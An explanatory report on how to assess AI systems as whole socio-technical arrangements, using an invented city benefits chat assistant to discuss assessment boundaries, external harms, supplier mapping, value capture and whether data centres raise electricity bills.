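# Assessing AI systems as socio-technical wholes: external harms, value flows and supporting infrastructure

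## What it means to assess a whole system

A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and physical infrastructure through which it operates. Assessing an AI system as a whole means examining all of these parts and their effects, including effects on people who never use the software. Most AI safety testing covers only the trained model.

In this invented example, a city benefits office buys a chat assistant. Claimants ask it about rent support, deadlines and paperwork. The same product also ranks incoming claims so caseworkers know which to check for fraud. It handles 200,000 prompts a month. The vendor built it on a language model that another company trained. That model has passed tests of accuracy (whether it answers benchmark questions correctly), bias (whether its answers differ by ethnicity or sex) and refusal (whether it declines improper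 requests).

The office is right to want those scores. But nobody can read off them:

- whether a claimant who gets a correct but confusing answer still misses the deadline;
- what happens to a family's rent money while the office runs a fraud check on an honest claim, and how the family appeals;
- whether caseworkers read a highly ranked file with an open mind or treat the rank as a verdict;
- what becomes of claimants without internet access if the office cuts its telephone staff;
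- what the people who labelled the training data earned, and what the work did to them;
- how much electricity and water the prompts use, and who lives beside the data centre that runs them;
- who keeps the savings.

If one prompt in a hundred drew a wrong answer, a rate many buyers would be satisfied with, there would be 2,000 wrong answers a month. The harm would depend largely on what the office had arranged for people who acted on them.

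### Terms

The phrase "AI system" causes confusion because it has a narrow and a broad sense. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a pre-trained model with any later tuning and any input and output filters, ready to go into a product. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the whole deployed arrangement, including procurement practices and staff incentives. Without separate terms for the two, a vendor could honestly call the benefits assistant a safe AI system in the narrow sense while a claimant had good grounds to deny it in the broad one.

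| Term | Meaning | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network | The language model underneath the assistant |
| Product | The service built on the model | The chat window, the fraud ranking and their filters |
| Whole system | The product with its users, affected people, suppliers and infrastructure | All of that plus claimants, caseworkers, the vendor, data workers and data centres |
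| External harm (externality) | An uncompensated cost that falls on people other than those who make, sell, buy or use the system | Noise beside a data centre; hours that a charity's advisers spend correcting wrong answers |
| Supporting infrastructure | The data centres, hardware, energy, water, networks and human data work that a system depends on | The servers that process the prompts; the people who labelled the data |
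| Impact assessment | A structured study of a system's likely or actual effects on people, rights or the environment | A study before launch, repeated once the assistant is running |

Claimants who type questions into the product are users, but it also ranks claims from people who applied on paper. Those applicants are outsiders, so a wrongful fraud check on one of them is an external harm.

### How reliable parts can form an unsafe whole

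The practice of treating a technology and its workers as one unit comes from research on British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and organisations, was studying ways to raise productivity in the newly nationalised industry. Machinery had improved faster than output, and absenteeism averaged 20%. Trist's first-hand account, *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981), describes how the "longwall" method of mining had broken the work into one-man-one-task jobs under coercive supervision. On a new seam in South Yorkshire, the men had organised themselves into small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely ran their own affairs. Accidents were infrequent there, absence was low and output was high. Trist concluded that results depended on the fit between equipment and social arrangement. Better roof control had also changed how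 the men could mine the new seam, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from fit. It did change the unit of study from the machine or the worker to the two together. Trist went on to apply the idea to work groups, whole organisations and society.

Safety engineers came to a similar view by studying accidents. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson recounts one at an English chemical plant. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled the reaction. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. It did so when a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox. By coincidence, the catalyst had just been added and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase. The flow therefore stayed low, the reactor overheated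 and its contents escaped into the air, even though every component, including the software, had met its specification.

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concludes from such cases that safety is an emergent property, one that arises from the interaction of parts and that no part has by itself. An engineer can state a valve's reliability, the probability that it will behave as specified over time and under given conditions, but calling the valve safe is meaningless without knowing the plant around it. In this account, an accident is a failure of control, in which nobody set or nobody enforced a constraint that should have kept the interactions within bounds. In the reactor, the constraint is easy to name afterwards (no catalyst without enough cooling water). Leveson's hazard-analysis method, STPA, is a way of finding such constraints beforehand.

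Her more recent paper, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), analyzes the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands in the same way. An automatic device closed, as designed, to keep liquid out of the exhaust gas system. This trapped the gas, and its pressure burst the reactor. Operators and designers believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid used to warm it. Scientists had once proved this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. A benefits office relies on the same kind of evidence if it keeps using a model's test scores from last year after the vendor has switched to a new version.

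Leveson chose these accidents to make a point, so they do not show how often reliable parts combine to cause accidents. She accepts that component failures still cause many losses, and offers the control view as an extension of older methods. The cases do show that reliable parts can combine to cause an accident, so a model passing its tests is not enough to establish that the service is safe.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the argument to AI, starting from Leveson's maxim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Predictive policing shows why high reliability is not sufficient. Developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs satisfy a fairness metric, but officers still have discretion and make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. Developers then train the next version on data from those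 arrests. The benefits office has a similar loop, because it finds fraud only among the claims it checks.

Dobbe also describes a real case like that of the invented office. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down SyRI, a Dutch government system that built risk profiles to detect benefits and tax fraud. Later that year the country's data protection authority concluded that a risk classification system had played a part in the childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than twenty-six thousand families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the designers' model of the process they were controlling left out how a false accusation affects a household. If they had included this, they would have seen the need for safeguards and a proper route of appeal, which a bias score for the classifier would not have provided.

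The other half of the maxim, that reliability is not necessary, is harder to accept. In principle, a service could be safe with an error-prone assistant if a caseworker checked every answer before it went out. Kroll and colleagues argue more cautiously that good results on tests of bias, robustness or alignment are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety. Their rule is more practical at the scale of the benefits office, where checking 200,000 answers a month at two minutes each would take about 6,700 hours, the full-time work of more than forty people.

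Kroll and colleagues also show how a good record in one setting can mislead in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker aircraft was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX-8. The airliner's version differed in key ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. A model's benchmark score is the same kind of evidence when a benefits office relies on it, because the score was measured in a different setting.

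The arrangement also keeps changing after someone assesses it. *The Missing Variable* (2025) lists five key attributes of socio-technical systems, taken from a textbook on the theory: interdependence, complexity, emergence, non-linearity and adaptability. Adaptability is easy to overlook in an office. Caseworkers may read every flagged file in the first month but very few after a year of plausible rankings and a rising caseload, and this change would not affect the model's scores.

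### Two schemes for deciding what to examine

If context determines whether a capability does harm, an assessor needs a systematic way to take context into account. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind do this in three layers, each with a different target.

The *capability* layer covers the model and its technical parts, including outputs, training data, filters and energy use per query. At the *human interaction* layer, evaluators study people using the product to learn whether it works for them, who it works badly for, and whether they come to rely on it too much. The *systemic impact* layer covers the product's effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

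A model might make false statements about who qualifies for rent support. A capability test measures how often it does so. An interaction study examines whether claimants believe the statements and give up their claims. A systemic study would examine whether fewer eligible people across the city now receive the benefit, including people who only heard the false rule from a neighbour. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once rather than in sequence.

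Weidinger and colleagues also propose who should do each kind of evaluation. Model developers are mainly responsible for assessing capability, and the firms that build applications are best placed to study interaction. Outside parties such as governments and civic groups are largely responsible for assessing systemic impact. The benefits office doesn't fit neatly into this division because it is a public body with a stake in the assistant's success, so an outsider ought to check whatever it reports about wider effects.

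Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, sort by type of impact instead. They developed their guide from workshops with experts in industry, academia, civil society and government. Its first part concerns the "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application, and has seven categories:

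- bias, stereotypes and representational harms;
- cultural values and sensitive content;
- disparate performance, where the system works worse for some groups;
- privacy and data protection;
- financial costs;
- environmental costs and carbon emissions;
- data and content moderation labour.

A further five categories concern people and society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalization and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; ecosystem and environment.

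Some of the seven are connected in ways that matter to a buyer. Providers typically charge by the token, the fragment of text that a model processes, and text in a language that is scarce in the training data tends to break into more tokens. When a claimant writes in such a language, the office may pay more for a worse answer.

Solaiman and colleagues concede that tests without a context give only narrow insight, but defend them because they can reveal patterns that would be unacceptable in any context. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) is more critical, arguing that designing the model cannot by itself ensure safety and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. The two positions are still close, because a bad enough test result can rule out a model everywhere but a good one cannot show that a particular use is safe.

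Both the seven categories of Solaiman and colleagues and the three-layer scheme of Weidinger and colleagues cover environmental cost and data labour. Weidinger and colleagues do so in scattered places. They treat energy use as an early indicator at the capability layer and local water supplies as a matter of systemic impact, and they suggest interviews with data annotators as part of the interaction layer. Solaiman and colleagues give each subject its own heading, which is useful because an assessor has to write something under a heading for labour, even if only that the vendor declined to answer. They also include financial costs and concentration of authority, which have no matching heading in Weidinger and colleagues' list of harms. Solaiman and colleagues discuss overreliance and trust, but they have no general layer for watching people use a product in its real setting, and they do not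 divide the work between developer, vendor and outsider.

Neither scheme covers in depth the organisation that runs the service: its targets, its appeals procedure, and who has the authority to switch the assistant off. Weidinger and colleagues leave organisational governance to broader safety audits. Yet much of the Dutch harm arose in the organisation, and to assess this part the assessor has to go back to Leveson and Dobbe. There are few examples to follow, since audits of system and organisational safety are still uncommon in AI, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

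### The order of work

An assessor of the benefits assistant first states the assessment boundary, which defines what the study examines and what it leaves out. The assessor then maps the suppliers and the money, labour, data and resources that pass between them, because nobody can measure the burden of a data centre without knowing that the assistant uses it. Surveys of existing evaluations then show which figures the office can reuse and which it must demand from the vendor or produce itself.

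The assessor uses the map to look for hazards in how claimants, caseworkers, managers and software affect one another. The next step is to measure energy use, emissions and water use, followed by damage around data centres and hardware factories, the working conditions of data workers, and the effects on people who never use the assistant. The office needs to look up its legal deadlines at the start, but it can't complete the documents that laws and standards require until it has these findings. The assessor then uses all the evidence to test the claim that the assistant is safe enough for this office and these claimants, in a structured argument that engineers call a safety case.

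## Deciding what the assessment includes

An assessor of the benefits assistant could examine only the chat window or extend the assessment as far as the mine that supplied copper for the servers. Leveson notes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a system is an abstraction, and that whoever defines it can draw its boundary anywhere. The technology doesn't determine the boundary, so the assessor needs a rule for choosing one. The four rules in common use come from different fields and address different questions, and a harm that is central under one can be left out under another.

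### Four rules for drawing the line

Safety engineers draw the boundary around what the designers can control. Leveson and Thomas recommend this in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) because the aim is to remove hazards or reduce their effects, which requires some control. They define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions outside it. In their example of a nuclear power plant, engineers cannot change the wind and may not control where the nearest city is, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard, and the wind is part of the environment. In the benefits office, a false fraud flag that stops a payment is a hazard, and a family with no savings is the worst-case environment. This rule is useful because somebody can act on every finding, but it leaves out whatever the analysts cannot change.

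Life cycle assessment follows a service from raw material to disposal, regardless of who controls each stage. The method comes from environmental science, and the international standards ISO 14040 and ISO 14044 set it out. The analyst picks a functional unit, such as one prompt, and traces everything needed to deliver it, including metals, chip factories, electricity, cooling water and the scrapping of old servers. A vendor therefore cannot shrink the result by closing its own server room and renting someone else's. But the method adds up quantities, and the total does not show who bears the burden. A litre of water from a wet region counts the same as a litre from a region in drought, unless the analyst weights for scarcity. A wrongful accusation of fraud also barely affects the total, because producing it uses hardly any electricity.

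Human-rights due diligence starts from an organisation and its business relationships. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) hold a company responsible for dealing with harms it causes or contributes to, and harms directly linked to its operations, products or services through a business relationship. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applied this standard to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). The guidance is for companies that supply inputs (data annotators, cloud providers, chip makers, investors), those that build and run AI systems, and those in any industry that use them.

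A city office can use the test, although it is not the intended reader. The office would cause harm by stopping an honest claimant's rent money. It would contribute to harm if it pushed the vendor's price so low that the labelling contractor had to cut wages. If the contractor underpaid people without that pressure, the office would still be linked to the harm through its vendor.

The test requires only a connection, not control, and companies should use whatever influence that connection gives them. The connection can be to a customer as well as a supplier. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, pointed out in *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence* that the OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies, revised in 2023, cover both, including misuse that the company could foresee. Before selling the fraud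 ranking, a vendor would therefore have to ask how the benefits office intends to use it.

However, due diligence gives a reluctant organisation a lot of discretion over what to assess. The effort should be proportionate to the company's size, its involvement and the severity of the harm, and a company whose AI poses little risk may put other problems first. The OECD's guidance also lets each company identify its own priority risks. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, called the guidance's failure to identify AI's many human and environmental risks a serious gap. Due diligence also works poorly where many small contributions add up to one harm, because no single customer has a clear link to that harm.

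Economists start from the people who are harmed and not compensated. Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) gives the example of sparks from railway engines that damage the surrounding woods. If the railway does not pay for the trees, it has no financial reason to prevent the sparks. An assessor who follows this rule looks for people who have no dealings with the system but are harmed by it, and who are easy to miss under the other three. But a strict reading of the rule leaves out anyone who is party to the arrangement, such as a claimant who uses the chat or a labeller who took the job.

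Economists also disagree about price effects. The OECD warns in *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (2026) that energy use by data centres may raise energy prices. Many economists would not count a higher price alone as an externality, since the seller gains what the buyer loses, but it can still leave a household unable to afford heating.

### The rules applied to the benefits office

| Harm | What the office controls | Raw material to disposal | Caused, contributed to or linked | Uncompensated cost to outsiders |
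|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant follows a wrong answer in the chat and misses a deadline | In | Out: not an environmental burden | In: caused | Out: the claimant is a user |
| A fraud check stops the rent money of an honest person who applied on paper | In | Out | In: caused | In |
| A charity's advisers spend hours correcting wrong answers | In, if somebody lists it as a loss | Out | Doubtful: hard to frame as a rights issue | In |
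| Violent material distresses a data labeller | Out | Out | In: linked through the vendor | Out: the labeller helps make the system |
| Noise keeps a data centre's neighbours awake | Out | Usually out | In: linked through the vendor | In |
| Generating electricity for the prompts releases carbon dioxide | Partly in: the office decides how much to use | In | In: linked through the vendor | In |
| A mine that supplies metal for servers pollutes a river | Out | In | In, but the link is remote | In |
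| Data centres together push up household electricity bills | Out | Out | Doubtful: no single customer is responsible | Disputed |

The control rule limits the assessment mostly to what happens at the office. Nobody at the office's project meeting can turn down a cooling fan in another county, so the assessment leaves out the sleep that neighbours lose to its noise. The rule excludes many other external harms for the same reason. Harm often falls on outsiders because they have no influence over the people who could prevent it, and those people are often not at the project meeting either.

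Leveson is aware of the problem. The *STPA Handbook* allows losses, but not hazards, to involve things the designer does not control. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a chemical plant built far from any town. People later move closer for the jobs or the cheap land. The plant's designers cannot stop them, so it is convenient to draw the boundary around the plant and define the hazard as an uncontrolled release. But Leveson says analysts should also study the larger socio-technical system, which includes zoning laws, evacuation and medical care, all of which a government can control.

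This solution depends on somebody taking charge of the larger system. The authority that licensed the data centre may never have heard of the benefits assistant, and the office accounts for a tiny share of the centre's work. If someone complained, both the authority and the office could truthfully reply that the matter was outside their control.

The handbook's method for listing losses has a related weakness. The list can include any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, but Leveson and Thomas's examples of stakeholders are users, producers, customers and operators, and they suggest that management, regulators or customers may define the losses. A data centre's neighbours belong to none of these groups, so the assessor has to seek them out unless a regulator represents them.

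Control also depends on timing. Before the office signs a contract, it can ask where the servers are, demand pay records for the labellers, or choose another vendor. Afterwards it may not be able to do any of these things. An assessor who applies the control rule only then will record several things as uncontrollable that the office could have controlled before signing, so the boundary needs settling before the purchase.

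The control rule is better used to decide who must act, and the other rules to decide which harms count. To list the harms, the assessor asks what the office causes, contributes to or is linked to, and who outside the arrangement is harmed. Life cycle assessment provides the physical quantities. The assessor then names, beside each harm, someone with enough control to reduce it. If there is no such person, the harm stays on the list with a blank beside it. The city's leaders ought to see these blanks.

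### Whether "safety" covers external harms

Engineers in older industries would mostly treat noise and river pollution as safety issues, though the vendor may reply that they are not. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes clearer Chinese terms for a field where one word covers both safety and security, summarises the engineers' tradition. A safe system avoids intolerable harm to people, property, the environment or the mission, both in its intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Leveson gives an unusually broad example, a list of accidents drawn up by the designers of a spacecraft bound for an icy moon. The list included killing any organisms that might live there and making another mission fail, for instance by overusing a shared network of antennas. The second is an external harm even though nobody gets hurt.

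In AI, the word "system" often has a narrower meaning. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts published in January 2025 to inform governments, defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs, such as dangerous information. Dobbe criticised this within days in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. The report's definition of a system included models, interfaces and filters but not the people using them, which implicitly excluded remedies such as staff training, working protocols or a ban on some uses.

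Dobbe also objected that the definition confused safety with reliability, contrary to Leveson's maxim, but conceded that its references to "nefarious purposes" and "high-stakes settings" pointed beyond the output. The 2025 report also had sections on environmental risks, privacy and market concentration, but its definition of safety gave no reason for including them.

The second edition broadened the definition of safety but narrowed the coverage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines safety as being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. The definition no longer mentions "outputs", which brings it closer to Dobbe's position. But the report covers only "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, while the previous edition, according to a footnote, also addressed bias, environmental impacts,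 privacy and copyright. The 2026 report's definition of a system still includes only technical parts.

Bengio and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what they include. They keep a chapter on labour markets, although workers can lose their jobs to software without any misuse or malfunction. By their definition, an AI service could count as safe if it ran perfectly while its data centre drained a town's wells.

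They make the best published case for a narrow scope. Uncertainty is greatest at the frontier, so careful analysis is especially valuable there, and other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, can cover the broader effects. Some harms could also become very severe before there is good evidence of them. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Even a very broad study of a benefits office would not have revealed that possibility.

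Tractability is another argument for a narrow scope. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University favours a socio-technical approach but fairly presents the case for focusing on the model. Supporters of that focus argue that one intervention during training or release can reduce risk across many later uses, especially misuse, and that some outputs are harmful in themselves and are easiest to stop at the source.

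Kroll and colleagues reject questions of existential risk from hypothetical future AI, especially when these draw attention away from how risk arises in real systems. Their complaint about attention is fair, but it does not show that catastrophic risks are small. Testers can be right to check AI systems for weapons knowledge even if too few people are measuring noise near data centres.

In *Singapore Consensus*, the earlier edition of the research priorities from a conference in Singapore, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) take a position between the two. They cover only technical research, not policy, but they list system safety assessment as a priority. They point out that when a company discovers alarming behaviour in its AI, the risk depends partly on whether staff have a way to bring it to senior leaders. They also want assessors to analyse how AI might interact with social, economic and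 political structures to create risks that tests of a single system would miss. They call technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for AI's overall safety.

There are strong reasons to divide the work into narrow studies, but they don't justify calling a service safe when its worst harms are left for someone else to study. If a vendor has tested for misuse and malfunction, its certificate should list those two things. A claimant who reads that experts have found the assistant "safe" will reasonably assume they examined the fraud checks.

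### How boundaries go wrong

The most obvious failure is to draw a boundary that makes the system look better than it is. Suppose the assistant saves the office 1,000 staff hours a month but also gives 2,000 wrong answers, and one in five of them sends a claimant to a charity adviser for an hour. A study that covers only the office would report a saving of 1,000 hours, while one that includes the charity would report 600. The first study might be honest about everything inside its boundary. A simple precaution is to use the same boundary for benefits and harms, so that an office claiming gains for the whole city also has to count harms across the whole city.

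An organization can draw an assessment's boundaries in a way that makes its system look good without acting in bad faith. The Knight essay cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that the structures and routines companies develop for efficiency can filter out the information about risk that regulators want. In the benefits office, the IT department will tend to define the assistant as software because it manages software. The appeals procedure belongs to another department, so it may never come up.

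Assessors can also draw the boundary around the most visible failure. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the recovery effort concentrated on the broken levees and produced a $14.5 billion flood control system. The Knight essay argues that weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, and that studying the levees alone gives a limited view of what needs fixing. It proposes starting from the harm and tracing back to its causes, whereas much AI safety work starts from a model's capability and reasons forward.

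One problem with wide boundaries is double counting. If the vendor and its cloud provider each report the electricity that the assistant used, adding the two figures counts it twice. But two organisations can both be fully responsible for the same harm. In Leveson's account, a chemical plant's designers and the government agency that inspects the plant may both have duties concerning the same leak. The assessor should therefore count each quantity once but list everyone who has a duty to reduce it.

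Another problem is knowing where to stop, since every supplier has suppliers. Kroll and colleagues say the practice in system safety is to include as much of a system's development, operation and management as is necessary to assess its paths to defined losses. This only works if the assessor has defined the losses first. If they include "serious psychological injury to a worker", the assessment should cover the labelling contractor, because there is a plausible path to that loss through the contractor's work, but probably not the firm that cleans the contractor's windows.

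For physical burdens, ISO 14044 permits an analyst to omit a stage only if this does not significantly change the study's conclusions. Nobody can be sure of this without studying the stage, but a deliberately pessimistic estimate is usually enough. If multiplying the likely emissions from the caseworkers' keyboards by ten would barely change the total, the assessor can leave the keyboards out.

There is also a limit to what one buyer can reasonably study. The Knight essay recommends that organisations deploying AI assess the risks of their own uses and not systemic risks. This seems right for effects such as changes in regional electricity prices, because the benefits office could give a regulator its usage figures but could hardly run the study itself. The recommendation would not excuse the office from assessing what happens to the city's own claimants.

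### Recording what is left out

Every assessment leaves something out, and the *STPA Handbook* tells analysts to document any losses they explicitly exclude. Published reports vary in how well they do this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls military uses an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them, citing its research focus, and doesn't say who might cover them. Bengio and colleagues name the subjects they dropped and mention the United Nations panel as one place for the broader concerns. The OECD handles exclusions best. Its AI guidance doesn't cover mining raw materials or manufacturing hardware components, but a note directs readers to the separate guidance on minerals and on electronics that does.

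A workable rule for the benefits office is to accept an exclusion only if the record states who would bear the harm, why the study leaves it out, who else could act on it or is studying it, and what would bring it back into scope.

| Left out | Who would bear it | Reason | Who else could act | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's use of the same language model to develop weapons | The general public | The office's purchase has almost no effect on it | The model's developer; government testing bodies | The developer weakens its safeguards |
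| The manufacture of the caseworkers' existing computers | People living near the factories | The office would own the computers anyway | The computer makers | The office buys new machines to run the assistant |
| Job losses in call centres across the country | Telephone staff elsewhere | One office's effect is too small to detect | The national labour ministry | The office cuts its own telephone staff |

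The first entry is the danger that a narrow safety report would focus on. A broad assessment can also have large gaps, and its readers need to know about them just as much.

Assessors may leave a harm unmeasured if they cannot get the data, but the harm should stay on the list of losses, marked as unknown. Otherwise a vendor could improve its result by withholding data. Harms that nobody in the office can prevent should also stay on the list.

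The office should consult others before it settles the list. The OECD expects organisations to give affected people a chance to comment before major decisions, and choosing what to assess is one of these. The office could send a draft to claimants' groups and the advice charity while there is still time to change it. The final list should then appear on the same page as the verdict, because few people who read that the assistant is safe enough will check an appendix for what the assessor did not examine.

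## Mapping suppliers, dependencies and who gains or pays

A list of harms leaves out how they reach people and who profits from the arrangement that causes them. To cover both, the assessor of the benefits assistant needs a map of the suppliers and affected people, showing what passes between them, and a record of who gains and who loses.

### Building the map

The easiest place to start is the office's contract with the vendor, because the office already has a copy. The vendor pays a model developer for each token. The developer trained the model on published text and on examples from a labelling contractor, and it rents computing time from a data-centre operator, which buys chips and electricity. The assessor then works in the other direction, from the office to its caseworkers, the claimants and the charity that advises them. Finally, the assessor adds the regulators with authority over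 parts of the arrangement, and people with no contract, such as the data centre's neighbours and the other customers on its electricity grid.

Organisations that test models are easy to overlook. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that the usual maps have no place for evaluation, because it is neither a product that flows downstream nor one of a firm's own activities. Yet test scores influence which models customers buy and which companies investors fund. Testers may also have a conflict of interest when the companies they assess pay them.

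| Link | What passes | Evidence so far | Could the office replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker to data-centre operator | Processors | Operator's public statements | No |
| Data-centre operator to model developer | Computing time | None: the vendor has not named the site | Only by changing vendor |
| Labelling contractor to model developer | Labelled examples | None | Only by changing vendor |
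| Testing organisation to vendor | Benchmark scores | Published results | Yes, with its own tests |
| Model developer to vendor | Answers, charged by the token | Vendor's word | The vendor could, after new tests |
| Vendor to office | Chat window and fraud ranking | Contract | Yes, after a new tender |
| Claimants to vendor | Questions and personal details | Contract and a sample of logs | Yes, by keeping a telephone line |
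| Office to claimants | Answers, payments and fraud checks | Case records | Claimants have no other office |
| Data centre to other electricity customers | Higher or lower bills | Regulator's filings, not yet read | No |

The "evidence" column matters because a neat diagram can hide how little the assessor knows. In this case, the vendor provided no information about the data centre or the labellers.

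Researchers have mapped AI supply in several ways, each of which leaves something out. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh wrote one of the early papers on algorithmic supply chains in 2023. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), they were concerned with responsibility as AI systems become more modular, so that many actors share the work of developing, deploying and operating them. A map of this kind records organisations and what each contributes.

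*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) records datasets, models and applications as assets and links them by their dependencies. Some dependencies are technical, such as the Bing search engine's reliance on the model GPT-4, and others are social. By 16 March 2023, the public graph had 262 assets from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies. If somebody finds a serious fault in a dataset, a graph like this helps identify the applications that inherited it. But because claimants and charity advisers' time are not assets, the graph leaves them out.

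*The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2023) reviews 67 sources and recommends a broader view that puts actors in their context and counts the many kinds of resources that go into an AI system. This view can include caseworkers' judgement and public money. Because it sets no limit on what to map, the assessor needs the list of losses first. For the benefits office, a graph of assets works well for the technical half of the map and a value chain for the human half.

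The map should also record how hard each supplier would be to replace. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that a technology becomes infrastructure when others organise their practices around it and cannot replace it without significant disruption. By this test, the assistant would become infrastructure once the office dismissed its telephone staff, and the vendor could then raise the price.

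Suppliers also differ in what they know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how users may not learn of a risk. A supplier may keep it confidential for commercial reasons or may not realise that it created the risk, and some risks appear only when several suppliers' technologies interact. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The assessor can note these four factors beside each supplier on the map, then test the map on a realistic event, for example by asking who would tell the caseworkers if the model developer released a new version.

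### From supplies to value

A supply map shows that the vendor serves the office, but not whether the deal is good for anyone. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, separates value creation from value capture and treats price and profit as only partial signals of benefit. An assessor can work with these definitions:

- Value *created* is benefit that would not exist without the system, minus the resources and harm it costs.
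- Value *transferred* moves from one party to another and leaves the total unchanged.
- Value *captured* is what a party keeps.
- Value *extracted* is what a party captures by imposing a cost that others neither agreed to nor received fair payment for.

Suppose the 1,000 staff hours the assistant saves each month are worth $30,000, and the 400 hours the charity loses to its wrong answers are worth $12,000. The vendor charges $15,000 and spends $8,000 to provide the service. The arrangement creates $10,000 of value a month ($30,000 minus $8,000 minus $12,000). The office gains $15,000, the vendor gains $7,000 and the charity loses $12,000. If the vendor raised its fee by $5,000, that would be a transfer from the office to the vendor, and the total would stay at $10,000.

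To say that the office and vendor *extract* value from the charity is partly a moral judgement, so the assessor should give the grounds for it. The grounds here are fairly strong, because the charity never agreed to correct the assistant's mistakes.

The charity's 400 hours are an externality because the charity is an outsider and nobody pays it. If a city grant covered the hours, they would still be a cost, but not an external one. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) does not count replacing workers with AI as an externality in itself, but it does count possible consequences, such as lower payroll-tax revenue when more people need public support.

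| Flow | Who pays | Who gains | Who bears the risk | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fee | City taxpayers | Vendor | The city, if it can no longer manage without the assistant | The office, at renewal |
| Staff time saved | Claimants who needed to speak to a person | The office | Claimants with unusual cases | Councillors and the staff union |
| Fraud ranking | Honest claimants whose payments stop | The office, when it finds real fraud | Everyone who claims, including on paper | Claimants, if they know of the ranking and can appeal |
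| Correcting wrong answers | The charity | The office and vendor | Claimants who never reach the charity | Nobody with a contract |
| Text that trained the model | Writers, if nobody paid them | Model developer | Writers whose work it replaces | Writers, in court |
| Labelled examples | Labellers, if the pay is too low | Model developer | Labellers | Labellers, who may lose the work |
| Grid upgrades for the data centre | Possibly all the utility's customers | Data-centre operator | Those customers, if the centre uses less power than forecast | Customers, through the utility's regulator |

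The assessor should look for rows where the people who bear the risk have no practical way to object. Some of these gaps are easy to fix. The office could give the charity a named contact and a right to report faults, and it could tell people who apply on paper that software ranks their claims.

### Whether data centres raise other people's electricity bills

The last row includes the word "possibly" because the effect of data centres on electricity bills is disputed. An electricity bill pays for power, for keeping enough power stations available and for the network. A new data centre can raise the price of power because the grid has to run more expensive generators. It can also lower bills because its payments help to cover the large fixed costs of networks and power stations.

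*Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) describes how these costs can shift to other customers. US regulators typically set the revenue a utility may collect and divide it among customer classes, often by their share of demand at peak times. If a utility adds capacity for a data centre that then uses less power than planned, existing customers can pay for the spare capacity. Average rates can fall, however, if the new investment is modest and the centre makes fuller use of existing equipment.

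A hypothetical utility shows how narrow the difference can be between data centres lowering and raising the fixed cost per unit of electricity. The utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year and sells 6 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), so its fixed cost is 10 cents per kWh. It spends another $90 million a year on equipment for data centres that expect to buy 1.2 billion kWh. The fixed cost falls to 9.6 cents per kWh if they buy that much, but rises to 10.5 cents if they buy half.

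In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) compared US states from 2015 to 2024 and estimated that each 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 0.4%. A simple comparison could mislead because developers may choose states where they expect cheap power. They therefore used the length of each state's interstate highways in a 1947 plan. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways and attract data centres, but the plan should not otherwise affect today's electricity prices once the analysis accounts for population and economic output.

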